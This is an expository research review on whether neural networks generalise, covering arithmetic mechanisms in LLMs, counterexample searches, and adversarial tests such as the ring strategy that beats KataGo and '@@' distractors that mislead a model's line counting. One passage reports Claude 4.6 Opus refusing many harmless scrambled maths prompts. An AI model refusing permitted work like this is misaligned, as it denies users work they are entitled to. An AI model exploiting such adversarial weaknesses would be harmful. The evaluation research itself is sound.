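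Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. For example, one neuron is active on 226 − 68 because the result lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the logits of answers in that range, including 158. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when an operand falls in some range. Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the top neurons in Llama3-8B into such types and called the collection a bag of heuristics. Disabling all the neurons of one type lowered accuracy on the matching problems by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. Disabling the neurons that matched a particular problem lowered accuracy much more than disabling the same number of other neurons.

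These two accounts are compatible in part, because a neuron that responds when the sum ends in 5 can be described either as a heuristic or as reading the period-10 circle. Lindsey and colleagues' two paths similarly combine a range rule with a last-digit rule. Nikankin and colleagues object that periodic features are only part of the explanation, and the 25% of performance lost with the fitted waves is consistent with that objection.

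Both studies explain the models' successes better than their failures, because they ran their main interventions on problems that the models already got right. Nikankin and colleagues also compared right and wrong answers in Llama3-8B. The wrong answers had more matching heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. Kantamneni and Tegmark tested all 10,000 two-digit sums, so there is no need to infer how well the models generalise across them. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%, so none of the three has a general solution even on this small domain.

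### When partial rules add up to a general solution

A general solution can include memorised pieces. Children learn the 100 sums of two digits by heart, and with correct carrying they can use these to add numbers of any length. Each column involves two digits and a carry of 0 or 1, which makes 200 cases. If a procedure handles all 200 correctly, passes the carry on correctly, and applies the same rules in every column, it gets the first column right, then the second, and so on for every column.

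For a language model to generalise by combining partial rules, the rules must cover every case that can arise and combine correctly where several apply, and the model must reuse them wherever the same case recurs. Most published evidence concerns coverage, but much of the risk lies in the other two requirements.

A network can handle every column it was trained on and still fail to reuse its rules in a new one. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) splits addition into summing a pair of digits, detecting a carry and using it. Its training curves for five-digit addition show that the network learned each answer digit independently. A network with separate rules for each column could solve all 10 billion five-digit problems with about 900 column cases (100 for the units and 200 for each of the others), but it would have no rule for a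 sixth column.

Some evidence also suggests that language models treat digits separately. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) identified groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, then swapped one group's activations between two sums. If the model treats digits separately, giving the units group in 347 + 231 = 578 its activations from 261 + 512 = 773 should change the answer to 573. In Llama 3 8B, such swaps produced exactly the intended answer 51% of the time for units, 33% for tens and 68.5% for hundreds. In the larger Llama 3 70B, the rates were 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

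These sums had no carries, so the digits did not interact and the main experiment could not show whether the groups combine correctly. Baeumel and colleagues report that, in a supplementary experiment, Llama 3 8B used the same mechanisms for sums with carries. The groups were also large, covering about 60% of the neurons in each layer examined, so the experiment is stronger evidence that the model treats digits separately than that it follows any precise rule.

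Carrying is harder for a language model than for a child because the model writes the leftmost digit first. 4444 + 5555 is 9999, but 4444 + 5556 is 10000, so the first digit can depend on the last column. A column passes an incoming carry along when its digits sum to 9. Rules that use only the next one or two columns give the right answer unless a chain of such columns makes the digit depend on a column further to the right.

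A random test will rarely include a long chain. With uniformly random 32-digit numbers, the chance of eight or more consecutive columns summing to 9 is about one in 4.4 million. A set of 20,000 such sums almost certainly contains no example, although infinitely many exist if the claim covers numbers of any length. *The Confidence Shortcut* (2026) therefore tests chain lengths separately. It trains models that can fill in the digits of an answer in any order on 20,000 random sums of this size, then tests them on 500 examples for each minimum chain length. It also points out that writing the units first removes the difficulty. If a column's digits sum to 9 and the model has written 0 there, a carry must have come in and another must go out, so the model can work out the carry into each column from the neighbouring column alone.

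Suppose a procedure handles 199 of the 200 column cases correctly but gets 6 + 9 with an incoming carry wrong. It fails on 65 + 95, so it is not a general solution. It would get about 98% of random five-digit sums right, because the bad case comes up in about one column in 200. At 100 digits, its accuracy would be about 61%. Someone who tested only short sums would see a nearly perfect adder with rare, apparently random errors.

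### Carrying errors in newer models

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) found something similar in much larger models, including Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all released in 2025. They gave each model 100 random sums at every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for only the answer. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when it could run code, but it still made mistakes when it didn't use the tool or copied the result incorrectly.

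Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's addition errors, 62.9% of GPT-5's and 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds the numbers as if one of them had shifted sideways. The other is a close-carry error, in which the model carries from a column that sums to 9 or fails to carry from one that sums to 10. About a fifth of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10.

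For several models, the close-carry errors looked independent of one another. If a model gets each close carry wrong with independent probability p, it correctly answers a sum containing n close carries with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 2%, that would be 92% for a typical 20-digit sum, which has four close carries, and 74% for a typical 75-digit sum, which has 15. This formula fitted Gemma 3 27B particularly well, while several other models made fewer errors than predicted at the last close carry.

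GPT-5's misalignment errors also show how a rule can depend on something irrelevant to the task. Its tokeniser, which splits text into tokens before the network processes it, cuts long numbers into groups of three digits starting from the left. The model was significantly more accurate when the number's length was a multiple of three, which leaves no shorter group at the end. If an adder reused one set of rules at every position, its accuracy would not depend on whether the length was a multiple of three.

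Bie and colleagues examined only outputs, so their categories describe errors consistent with a faulty carry, not the computation that produced them. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) provides some evidence from inside language models. It finds that when they add several numbers, their activations form a cluster for each answer digit, subdivided by the incoming carry, and that many errors occur in the zones between clusters. A carry represented as a position near a boundary, rather than as a clean 0 or 1, would produce the close-carry pattern. This link is plausible, but nobody seems to have demonstrated it in the models that Bie and colleagues tested.

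Training does not always produce a mixture of partial rules. *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) describes a transformer trained on multiplication with a space before each output digit. The network stores the incoming carry at the space and predicts the digit from there. The paper argues that this does not conflict with the findings on large language models, because their training data never required them to learn a systematic carry.

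### Board trackers and local rules

A similar dispute concerns whether networks learn models of the world that generates their data. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a transformer to predict legal moves in the board game Othello using only lists of earlier moves. Probes could recover the state of the board from its activations. When the researchers edited the activations to change a disc on the represented board, the predicted moves changed to fit the new position, even if no legal game could reach it. In another test, they removed all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, and the trained network still almost never predicted an illegal move.

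*OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics* (2024) reports that the same kind of network computes the board state from many separate rules, each covering a small part of the board. This interpretation differs from the earlier one, but both can be right, since the internal board could be the combined output of these local rules.

In Othello, local rules can also cover every case. A move is legal if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The board has only 1,036 such patterns, counting every starting square, direction and length. A network that represents the state of the board and checks every pattern has a general solution, even if the checks are unconnected. Nikankin and colleagues note that heuristics would suffice for legal board-game moves, whereas no single heuristic is likely to cover all arithmetic results.

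Probe results on ordinary games do not establish that the network's rules are complete. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, therefore test coherence directly with two tests. If two sequences of moves lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states, it should accept some continuation after one sequence that it rejects after the other. A network can fail both tests while nearly always choosing a valid next move, because many different states allow the same next move.

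Transformers trained on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan nearly always gave valid directions, but a map reconstructed from their outputs contained streets that do not exist. Forcing a detour at 1% of the turns cut one network's success from nearly 100% to about two-thirds. A network trained on randomly wandering routes handled detours far better, presumably because its training covered many more of the situations that a detour creates. On Othello, a network trained on random legal games did well on the coherence tests, while one trained on championship games did badly.

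Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, ask whether a network has learned a law that it can apply to a new task. They trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, which it learned to predict very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a few examples to predict the forces on the planets. If the network had been using Newton's law of gravitation internally, the new task should have been easy. Instead, the forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law that changed from one set of solar systems to another.

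This result counts against claims that the network found Newton's law. It has less bearing on claims about new orbits from the training distribution, which the network predicted well. Fine-tuning also changes the network, so a failure could mean that the network lacked the law or that it did not use the law for the new task. I think the inconsistency between solar systems makes the first explanation more likely.

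### Tracing answers to training documents

Another way to investigate memorisation is to ask which training documents an answer depends on. Training-data attribution estimates this without retraining the model. The usual method, the influence function, estimates how much the log-probability of an answer would change if one document had counted slightly more in training:

influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ).

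Here θ is the trained weights, f is the log-probability of the answer, and L(z, θ) is the model's loss on document z. ∇ gives the direction and rate of steepest increase, and H describes how the total training loss curves around θ. A document scores highly if learning from it would move the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to compute, so researchers approximate it.

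In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) scored five million training documents by their influence on how two models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, handled factual questions and simple mathematical ones, such as finding the slope of a line. For factual questions, the answer appeared among the 500 most influential documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 37% for the larger one. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Documents that influenced one slope problem also tended to influence slope problems with different numbers, and many of them explained the procedure or implemented it in code.

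This is good evidence against the idea that the models mostly retrieved stored answers to these questions. It doesn't show whether they learned a general solution or a bag of heuristics, because documents about slopes could teach either one. Five million documents are also a small sample of the training data, so an answer could have come from a document outside the sample. The scores also estimate the effect of slightly changing a document's weight in training, not of removing the document and retraining.

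A training document can contain an answer without having influenced the model's output. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang et al., 2024) estimated how much documents across the full training data of an 8-billion-parameter model influenced its outputs, and found that the documents stating a fact were often not the most influential. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, instead searches trillions of training tokens for exact matches with a model's output, but a match shows only that the model could have copied the text.

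For addition, a simpler check is to test the model on long numbers. There are about 8 × 10^39 pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a random pair almost certainly did not appear in training, and the model cannot have memorised the answer. This check does not work with short sums such as 36 + 59, which the model may have memorised.

### Whether such a mixture amounts to understanding

Sceptics argue that language models only reproduce statistical patterns in text, and the arithmetic results support this view. A person who understood carrying would not treat 9 and 10 as hard cases, or add more accurately when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Claude 3.5 Haiku also described a method it did not use, which looks like an imitation of an explanation.

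In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) distinguish three levels of understanding instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question: connecting different descriptions of the same thing, representing facts about the world and how they change, and finding a principle that replaces a collection of memorised facts. They count the discovery of a circuit that connects such facts as evidence of the third level. But they stress that models run several mechanisms in parallel, which makes any understanding the models have very different from a person's.

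Freeborn makes the idea of degrees more precise by proposing that a system understands something to the extent that it has an internal model that is more compact than a list of cases and supports reliable predictions. A system that only memorises has no understanding in this sense. He suggests that neural networks typically have fractured understanding, made up of fragments that are each reliable in their own area but not unified by a few reusable principles.

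The mixtures found in arithmetic fit this description well. A last-digit rule that also works in citations and astronomical tables is more than a stored answer, and its reuse is hard to explain if the model has no understanding at all. But a model can have a high degree of understanding in Freeborn's sense and still get 65 + 95 wrong, so such understanding cannot support a claim that the model adds correctly on every input.

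## Constructing counterexamples

A counterexample is an input in the claimed domain for which the model produces a wrong output. For example, a wrong answer to 65 + 95 refutes the claim that a model can add any two numbers, even if nobody knows how the model adds. Random tests seldom find counterexamples when failures are rare, so researchers construct them. They can start from the task, a simplified copy of the network, or what they know about the original network's mechanism.

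### What a failure refutes and what a failed search supports

A single valid counterexample disproves a claim about every input, but usually not a claim about average accuracy. A network that is right on 99.9% of the 2.2 trillion strings in the bracket task still gets about 2.2 billion wrong. Finding one of those failures, or a thousand, doesn't help determine whether the true accuracy is 99.9% or 60%, because the searcher picked the strings for being wrong. One counterexample disproves a claim about average accuracy only if that input is so common that it makes up a larger share of all inputs than the error rate the claim allows.

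A counterexample is valid only if the input belongs to the stated domain and the tester is sure of the right answer. Language models usually pick each token partly at random, so they may answer the same question differently on each run. A claim about such a model has to specify what counts as failing, for example giving a wrong answer in most of ten attempts.

A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret than one that finds a failure. Let s be the chance that the search would have found a failure if the network had any. Finding none then multiplies the odds that the network has a failure by 1 − s. If the probability of a failure was 50% before the search, it falls to 9% when s is 0.9, but only to 47% when s is 0.1. The number of inputs tried does not determine s, because a million tries in the wrong region may have almost no chance of finding a failure. One way to estimate s is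 to train networks with a known flaw and count how often the search finds it.

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, recall a case in which a very large test was misleading. Gorman and Sproat trained a network for number normalisation on 22 million examples. It made no errors on another 2.2 million that they used during development, but it made occasional errors on a blind test of 240,000. If the development set had been an independent sample from the same distribution, this result would have put the failure rate below about 1.4 in a million, and even two errors in the blind test would have been surprising. However, developers normally use such a set to choose between versions of a network, so it is no longer an independent test, and the two sets may also have differed in content.

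### Altering problems whose answers are known

The simplest way to build test inputs is to turn a solved problem into a template with slots, as Kim and colleagues did to find clusters of errors. For example, if a baker makes x trays of y rolls and sells z rolls, xy − z rolls are left. This holds whatever the baker's name and the numbers, as long as z is no larger than xy, so a program can compute the right answer to every version. The program can also add an irrelevant clause, such as "two of the trays are new", which leaves the answer unchanged.

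In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) tested 25 language models on altered questions from GSM8K, a popular collection of grade-school word problems. They made templates from 100 of its test questions and generated 50 versions of each, giving 50 test sets of 100 questions. For 21 of the 25 models, the score on the original questions was above the centre of the distribution of scores on the altered ones, often by more than one standard deviation. Changing only the names lowered accuracy less than changing the numbers. Adding a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer lowered accuracy the most, by up to 65%.

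Mirzadeh and colleagues also stress how much scores varied between the 50 sets. The gap between the best and worst set was more than 12% for Gemma2-9B and around 15% for Phi-3.5-mini. Gaps of this size need no explanation beyond chance, so they are weaker evidence of fragility than they look. If a model had an independent 85% chance of getting each question right, its score on 100 questions would have a standard deviation of 3.6 percentage points, and the best and worst of 50 sets would typically be about 16 points apart. The expected gap would be smaller if errors were concentrated in a few templates.

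Mirzadeh and colleagues offer two possible explanations for the systematic drop in scores from the original GSM8K questions. Some of those questions may have been in the models' training data, so memorisation would have inflated the original scores. They also hypothesise that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. However, the drop was negligible for GPT-4o and Llama3-8B, so even in 2024 the results did not support a single conclusion about all language models.

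### How newer models do on altered problems

Templates for altering grade-school maths problems now expose few failures. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered GSM-Symbolic problems. When the model wrote out its reasoning in words, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and the alteration turned a right answer into a wrong one on 1.8% of the problems. If both figures are shares of all 1,000 problems, 18 answers changed from right to wrong and about five from wrong to right, so the net drop understates the number of counterexamples. Letting the model write and run code did not make it more robust, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

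Tests with harder problems and stranger alterations reveal more. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) applies 13 transformations to problems from two years of AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. The transformations scramble the text but leave the mathematics unchanged. One reverses the letters in every word, another alternates the words of two different problems, and a third writes the text up and down the columns of a grid. Each prompt explains how to undo the scrambling.

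GPT-5.4 lost 3% of its accuracy on average and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 8%. Some open-weight models lost up to 54% on average and 100% on particular transformations. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mainly because it refused many of the scrambled prompts. A refusal is evidence against a claim that the model answers every such question, but it does not reveal an error in the model's mathematics.

Ordinary typing errors may harm a frontier model's performance more than these elaborate puzzles do. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard errors lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by an average of 14.7 percentage points when the model reasoned at length before answering. This was the largest drop of any frontier configuration tested, although accuracy on clean prompts was almost the same with and without the extended reasoning. The samples contained only 100 questions,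 so the comparison between configurations is rough. Typing errors can also destroy information, because a reader may be unable to tell which word or number the writer meant, whereas Golikov and colleagues' transformations are all reversible.

The most difficult problems come from Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, the proposal for a competition in which entrants will predict from a model's internals whether its correct answers survive such changes. To show that their templates can mislead strong models, they list nine cases from a public set of olympiad-level problems, including these five:

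| Model | Change to the problem | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Made unanswerable, for example by removing a premise | 100% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Answer-preserving edit by an expert | 70% | 20% |
| Qwen3.5 | Same structure, different subject | 60% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | Rephrased | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Typing errors | 60% | 30% |

These examples were selected, so they do not show how often a change lowers accuracy. Every percentage is a multiple of ten, which suggests about ten attempts per version. If so, a drop at least as large as Gemini's, from six correct answers to three, would happen by chance roughly 18% of the time. Anyone who tried a few dozen combinations of model, problem and change should expect several such drops even if the changes had no effect. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for a fall from ten correct answers to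 one. But the first row tests a different ability, because the model now has to recognise that the problem has no answer. That result refutes a claim that Qwen3.5 detects unanswerable problems, but does not show whether the model solves answerable ones by a general method.

### Whether a variant is as hard as the original

Whether it matters that a counterexample is harder than the original problem depends on the claim. If the claim is that a model solves a kind of problem for all values of the numbers, a wrong answer refutes it even if those numbers are unusually awkward. Difficulty matters when someone infers from a drop in accuracy that the model had memorised the original or relied on a shortcut, because a model with a sound but imperfect method would also do worse on harder variants.

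Mirzadeh and colleagues chose numbers close to those in GSM8K for this reason, and checked that the models could still do the arithmetic. Golikov and colleagues object that when a model fails after the numbers change, it is still unclear whether its reasoning or its calculation was at fault. Their scrambled prompts avoid this problem but require the model to decode the text before it can start on the mathematics. People can do the decoding with pen and paper, but it is still extra work, and reversing letters may be harder than the algebra for a model that reads text in multi-letter tokens.

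They therefore ran a second experiment without any scrambling, in which they gave models several unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the answer to the last. Five open-weight models, with 7 billion to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem when others came before it. That problem's wording, numbers and method of solution were unchanged, so the drop has to come from the text before it, most of which the model itself had written. The frontier models' performance declined less, but because of the cost they were tested on at most four problems in a row.

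Changing the numbers in an olympiad problem can alter its difficulty in ways that are easy to miss. Štefánik and colleagues print their template for one geometry problem, which GPT-5.2 got wrong when it was rephrased. The problem has a triangle ABC, a circle through A and B, and a segment BE whose length the solver must write as a fraction. In the published version, BC = 108, CA = 126 and AB = 39. Because 126² = 108 × (108 + 39), the line BC touches the circle only at B. For most other lengths, the line crosses the circle at a second point, which the solver has to find. A model that did well with the original lengths and badly with new ones might have memorised the answer, or it might have found the extra step hard.

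The answer key needs checking too, as the same template shows. The template's program computes BE as a decimal and then finds the closest fraction with a denominator below 1,000. If BC = 101, CA = 120 and AB = 40, which satisfy the conditions printed with the template, BE is exactly 6,212,409/448,709. The program would return a different fraction and mark a correct solution as wrong, unless the organisers screen out such lengths.

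Manual review and automated checks can both catch invalid variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues reviewed ten samples of every template by hand, and looked again at any question that fewer than two models had answered correctly. Golikov and colleagues used a program to confirm that they could recover each original problem from its scrambled form. Reversing mathematical notation can also create a backspace command that silently deletes a symbol, so they adjusted the text to prevent this.

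### Questioning a network about an extracted automaton

Templates can only vary what their designers thought to vary. Weiss and colleagues found a way to get candidate counterexamples from the network itself. Their method applies to recurrent networks that accept or reject whole strings. These networks read a string one symbol at a time and update a state, which is a list of numbers, after each symbol.

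The method is meant to describe the network as a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and a rule that determines the next state from the current state and the next symbol. For example, a two-state automaton can check whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. It starts in the "even" state, switches states at every 1, and accepts the string if it is in the "even" state at the end.

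Angluin's L* algorithm, published in 1987, can learn such a machine from a teacher that answers membership and equivalence queries. For a membership query, the teacher says whether the machine accepts a particular string. For an equivalence query, the teacher says whether a complete proposed automaton is correct and, if it isn't, must supply a string on which it fails.

Weiss and colleagues use the trained network as the teacher. Suppose it has learned the even-number task imperfectly and wrongly accepts 111. L* starts with membership queries on short strings, which the network answers by processing each string. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 11, and rejects 1. From these answers L* proposes the two-state automaton. This automaton rejects 111 but the network accepts it, so the correct reply to the equivalence query is 111.

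Equivalence queries are the hard part, because nobody can compare the automaton with the network on infinitely many strings. Weiss and colleagues instead compare it with a second simplified copy of the network, which they call an abstraction:

1. Divide the network's possible states into regions and treat each region as one state of a simple machine. At the start, all states belong to a single region.
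2. Explore this machine and the proposed automaton side by side, symbol by symbol, until they conflict.
3. Run the network on the string in dispute. If the automaton is wrong, return the string to L* as a counterexample.
4. If the abstraction is wrong, it has lumped together states that the network treats differently. Split the region and start exploring again.

Because the network's own output decides each disagreement, every string returned to L* is a counterexample to the automaton, but not necessarily a mistake by the network. To refute a generalisation claim, researchers also have to compare the network's answer with the target language. In the small example, 111 has an odd number of 1s, so the network's answer is wrong.

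Weiss and colleagues applied this to several networks with 100% accuracy on both their training and test sets. The strings that the method produced included many that the network misclassified:

| Target language | Training strings | Test strings | Misclassified, of those produced | Wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple email addresses | 40,000 | 2,000 | 3 of 7 | 25.net |
| Digits 1 to 5 in order, among letters | 20,000 | 2,000 | 5 of 14 | aca11 |
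| Lists in a simple data format | 20,000 | 2,000 | 8 of 13 | [S, |

The email network accepted an address with no @ sign, and the method found this failure in under two seconds. For comparison, Weiss and colleagues also answered the equivalence queries by trying random strings. In 400 seconds, this produced no counterexample beyond one they had supplied at the start. For this network, the failure of a random search to find counterexamples was therefore almost no evidence of generalisation.

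The method picks strings that expose disagreements, so the fractions in the table are not error rates. The networks may well have been right on nearly all strings like those in their test sets. Weiss and colleagues made the rejected examples in the email data by adding, removing, changing or moving a few characters in valid addresses. Such edits only occasionally remove the @ and everything before it, so the test set was unlikely to include a string like 25.net.

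The method can also give a favourable result. Weiss and colleagues trained 54 networks on randomly generated languages, and for 36 of them it extracted an automaton identical to the target. However, they point out that agreement between the automaton and the abstraction does not guarantee that either matches the network. In one of the 54 runs, the method extracted a two-state automaton from a network trained on a five-state language. The three automata extracted in that setting matched their networks on an average of about 93% of strings, so if the other two were nearly perfect, this one matched on only about 79%.

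The method works well only when a small automaton describes the network. For networks that had failed to generalise, it usually found several misclassified strings and then ran out of time while the automaton kept growing. The abstraction also depends on the single state that a recurrent network carries from symbol to symbol. A transformer attends to all earlier positions instead, so applying the method to current language models would need a different way to answer equivalence queries.

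### From a known circuit to an input that breaks it

If researchers know how a network gets its answers, they can work out which inputs it should get wrong and then test them. Lee and colleagues argue that interpretability should make predictions of this kind, which the network's behaviour can prove wrong. They judge that none of four common families of methods yet meets all their standards for a scientific claim.

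One of the best-known attempts is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The task, which Sutter and colleagues also used, is to complete a text about two named people. For example, "Ana and Ben found a pear. Ben gave it to" should continue with "Ana". In the proposed circuit, some attention heads detect that "Ben" has occurred before. Others use this signal to steer attention away from "Ben", and a last group, the name movers, copies the name that still gets attention.

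This account depends on only one name being repeated, so the model should do worse if an extra sentence repeats the other name too, as in "Ana and Ben found a pear. Ana was pleased. Ben gave it to". A person would still easily answer "Ana". As a control, the extra sentence can mention Ben instead, which keeps the prompt the same length but should not disrupt the circuit.

| Prompts | Model prefers the wrong name | Average lead of the right name's logit |
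|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7% | 3.55 |
| Extra sentence repeats the same name (control) | 0.4% | 3.64 |
| Extra sentence repeats the other name | 23.4% | 1.23 |

The control shows that merely adding a sentence does not cause the errors. So the prediction about where the model would fail was right, and the effect is large. But the model still preferred the right name more than three-quarters of the time, even though its signal for telling the names apart should have been badly confused. *Interpretability in the Wild* acknowledges that the circuit does not fully explain these cases. The heads that steer attention also respond to the second "Ana", which never happens in ordinary prompts and which the analysis had not covered. The paper also concedes that someone could have found the same failures by trial and error.

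Wang, Variengien and colleagues put the explanation itself to a similar test. They removed the same set of heads from the circuit and from the whole network, and compared how well the two still did the task. The result again depended on how they chose the heads. With randomly chosen sets, the two performed similarly. When they chose heads one at a time to make the gap as wide as possible, the difference reached 3.09, or 87% of the network's original lead. The network evidently has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. For example, when they disabled all the name movers, other heads took over their function and the lead shrank by only 5%. Anyone who had predicted from the circuit that this damage would ruin the model's performance would have been wrong.

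In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) carried out a similar exercise on Claude 3.5 Haiku, studying how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, such as old emails. In their main example, lines hold up to 50 characters, and 42 are already in use when the next word should be "aluminum". Adding a space and the word would bring the line to 51 characters, so the model should start a new line, and it gives the newline a probability of 0.79. Because the model receives tokens rather than characters, it has to keep a running count of their lengths. Certain attention heads look back to the previous newline to find where this count should start.

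When Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on other kinds of text, they found that the heads sometimes attended to the symbols "@@" instead. In records of changes to computer code, "@@" marks a place where it makes sense to start counting again. They therefore inserted "@@" into the ordinary prose of the example without changing the length of the line. The heads then gave part of their attention to "@@", and the model no longer predicted the newline correctly. Gurnee and colleagues call this a visual illusion, by analogy with the arrowheads that make a line look longer than it is. Inserting "@@" also misled the model when the prompt asked which of two lines was shorter.

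They then tried 180 pairs of characters in the same two positions. Most pairs reduced the newline's probability only moderately, and the newline usually remained the most likely output. A few pairs, mostly ones that programmers use in code or as separators, reduced it much more. Pairs that drew more attention away from the previous newline also tended to lower the probability more, as we would expect if distraction causes the failure.

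These tests don't give an error rate for the line counter, because all 180 used one prompt and Gurnee and colleagues do not estimate how often ordinary text contains a distracting pair. Knowing the mechanism narrowed the search to a few places, which raises the chance of finding a failure if one exists. It also makes a search that finds nothing more informative. If someone who understood these heads had tried the obvious distractors on many prompts and found no effect, that would be better evidence of reliability than finding no failures on a much larger number of random prompts. It still wouldn't cover failures that come from other parts of the network.

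### A losing pattern in superhuman Go programs

Simple counterexamples can exist even when a system's average performance is far better than any human's. In the board game Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, learned mostly by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible moves and plays better than the best professionals.

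In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it played Go badly by normal standards. Its main strategy was to let KataGo form a large ring of stones around a small group, then surround the ring from outside. KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the ring. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs that the attacker had never played, and expert human players could learn it and win without a computer's help.

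These games refute the claim that KataGo plays at a superhuman level against every opponent. They don't undermine its record against ordinary opponents, who almost never steer a game towards this pattern. KataGo had met few such positions in the enormous number of games it played against itself, so those games were no evidence that it could handle the pattern.

Training a network on its known failures can still leave it vulnerable to new attacks. KataGo's developers added positions with rings of stones to its training, and in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested the result along with two other defences. One alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them, over several rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which passes information between neighbouring points on the board, with a vision transformer, in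 case the original design was causing the weakness. Some of the defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of their games against the program trained on ring positions, 81% against the one trained over several rounds, and 78% against the vision transformer.

Most of the attacks that worked reliably were new versions of the ring strategy. The programs had learned to counter particular versions during training, but had not learned a rule that covered all versions. A tester who had only replayed the old attacks would have concluded that the weakness was gone. Supporting a claim about the retrained program therefore requires a new search for attacks, preferably by an attacker that can adapt to the program.

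When Tseng and colleagues published their results, none of the defences they had tried could withstand such an attacker. Go is a favourable case for the defender, because the rules are exact, each game has a clear winner, and a program can generate as many training games as its developers' computing power allows. There are too many possible games to check them all, so even if an attacker kept losing, another winning pattern might still exist. Only a proof could rule that out, and nobody has one for a network of this size.

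## Predicting behaviour on unseen inputs from the network's internals

In the "@@" experiment, researchers began by predicting where a language model would fail. Predicting a result before the test is a stricter check on an explanation than fitting known results, because researchers can adjust an explanation until it fits. Lee and colleagues argue that researchers can also use such predictions to decide between rival interpretations. If the neuron in their translation example tracks doctors rather than men, it should respond to a text about a female doctor.

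Two studies have tested this kind of prediction systematically. One predicts which of many networks will follow a particular rule on a new class of inputs, and the other predicts which of a single language model's answers are correct.

### What the 270 bracket networks learned

Li and colleagues trained bracket networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and weight decay of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, varying the initial weights and the order of the training data.

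Their OOD test consists of 1,000 strings like "())(", on which the equal-count and nested rules disagree. The nested rule labels all of them False, so OOD accuracy is the share of strings that a network labels False. A network that follows the nested rule scores 100%, one that follows the equal-count rule scores 0%, and one that follows the first-symbol rule scores about 55%, because about 55% of the strings begin with ")".

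| Layers (90 networks each) | OOD behaviour | Effect of weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 scored exactly 0%, 18 used the first-symbol rule, none learned the nested rule | All networks with weight decay learned equal-count |
| 2 | Mostly closer to nested; 15 scored at least 90% | Towards nested |
| 3 | Widest spread; 20 scored below 10% and 13 at least 90% | Towards equal-count |

Weight decay made the networks behave more alike, but it favoured different rules at different depths. Its benefits for modular addition would therefore have been a poor guide to its effect on these networks. The number of heads per layer made no significant difference. Changing only the initial weights or the data order usually had less effect than changing the depth, but in extreme cases it changed OOD accuracy by more than 90 percentage points.

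Only three of the 270 networks labelled every OOD string False. In studies of this kind, a prediction that a network "follows the nested rule" usually means that the network is closer to that rule than to the alternative, so the prediction can be correct even if the network gets many OOD strings wrong.

### Attention heads that track nesting

To predict the rule, Li and colleagues examined, on ID strings only, how much attention each head gives from the end-of-string marker to each bracket. They call a bracket a violation if the string up to and including it has more closing than opening brackets. In "())(((" only the third bracket is a violation. Both rules label this string False because it has four opening and two closing brackets, so it can occur in training.

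A head tracks violations on a string if it gives every violation more attention than every other bracket, or gives every violation less. In "())(((", a head that gives 40% of its attention to the third bracket and 10% to each of the others would qualify. Li and colleagues call a head hierarchical if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both violations and other brackets. The pattern is some evidence that the network uses the nested rule, because comparing totals doesn't require locating the violations.

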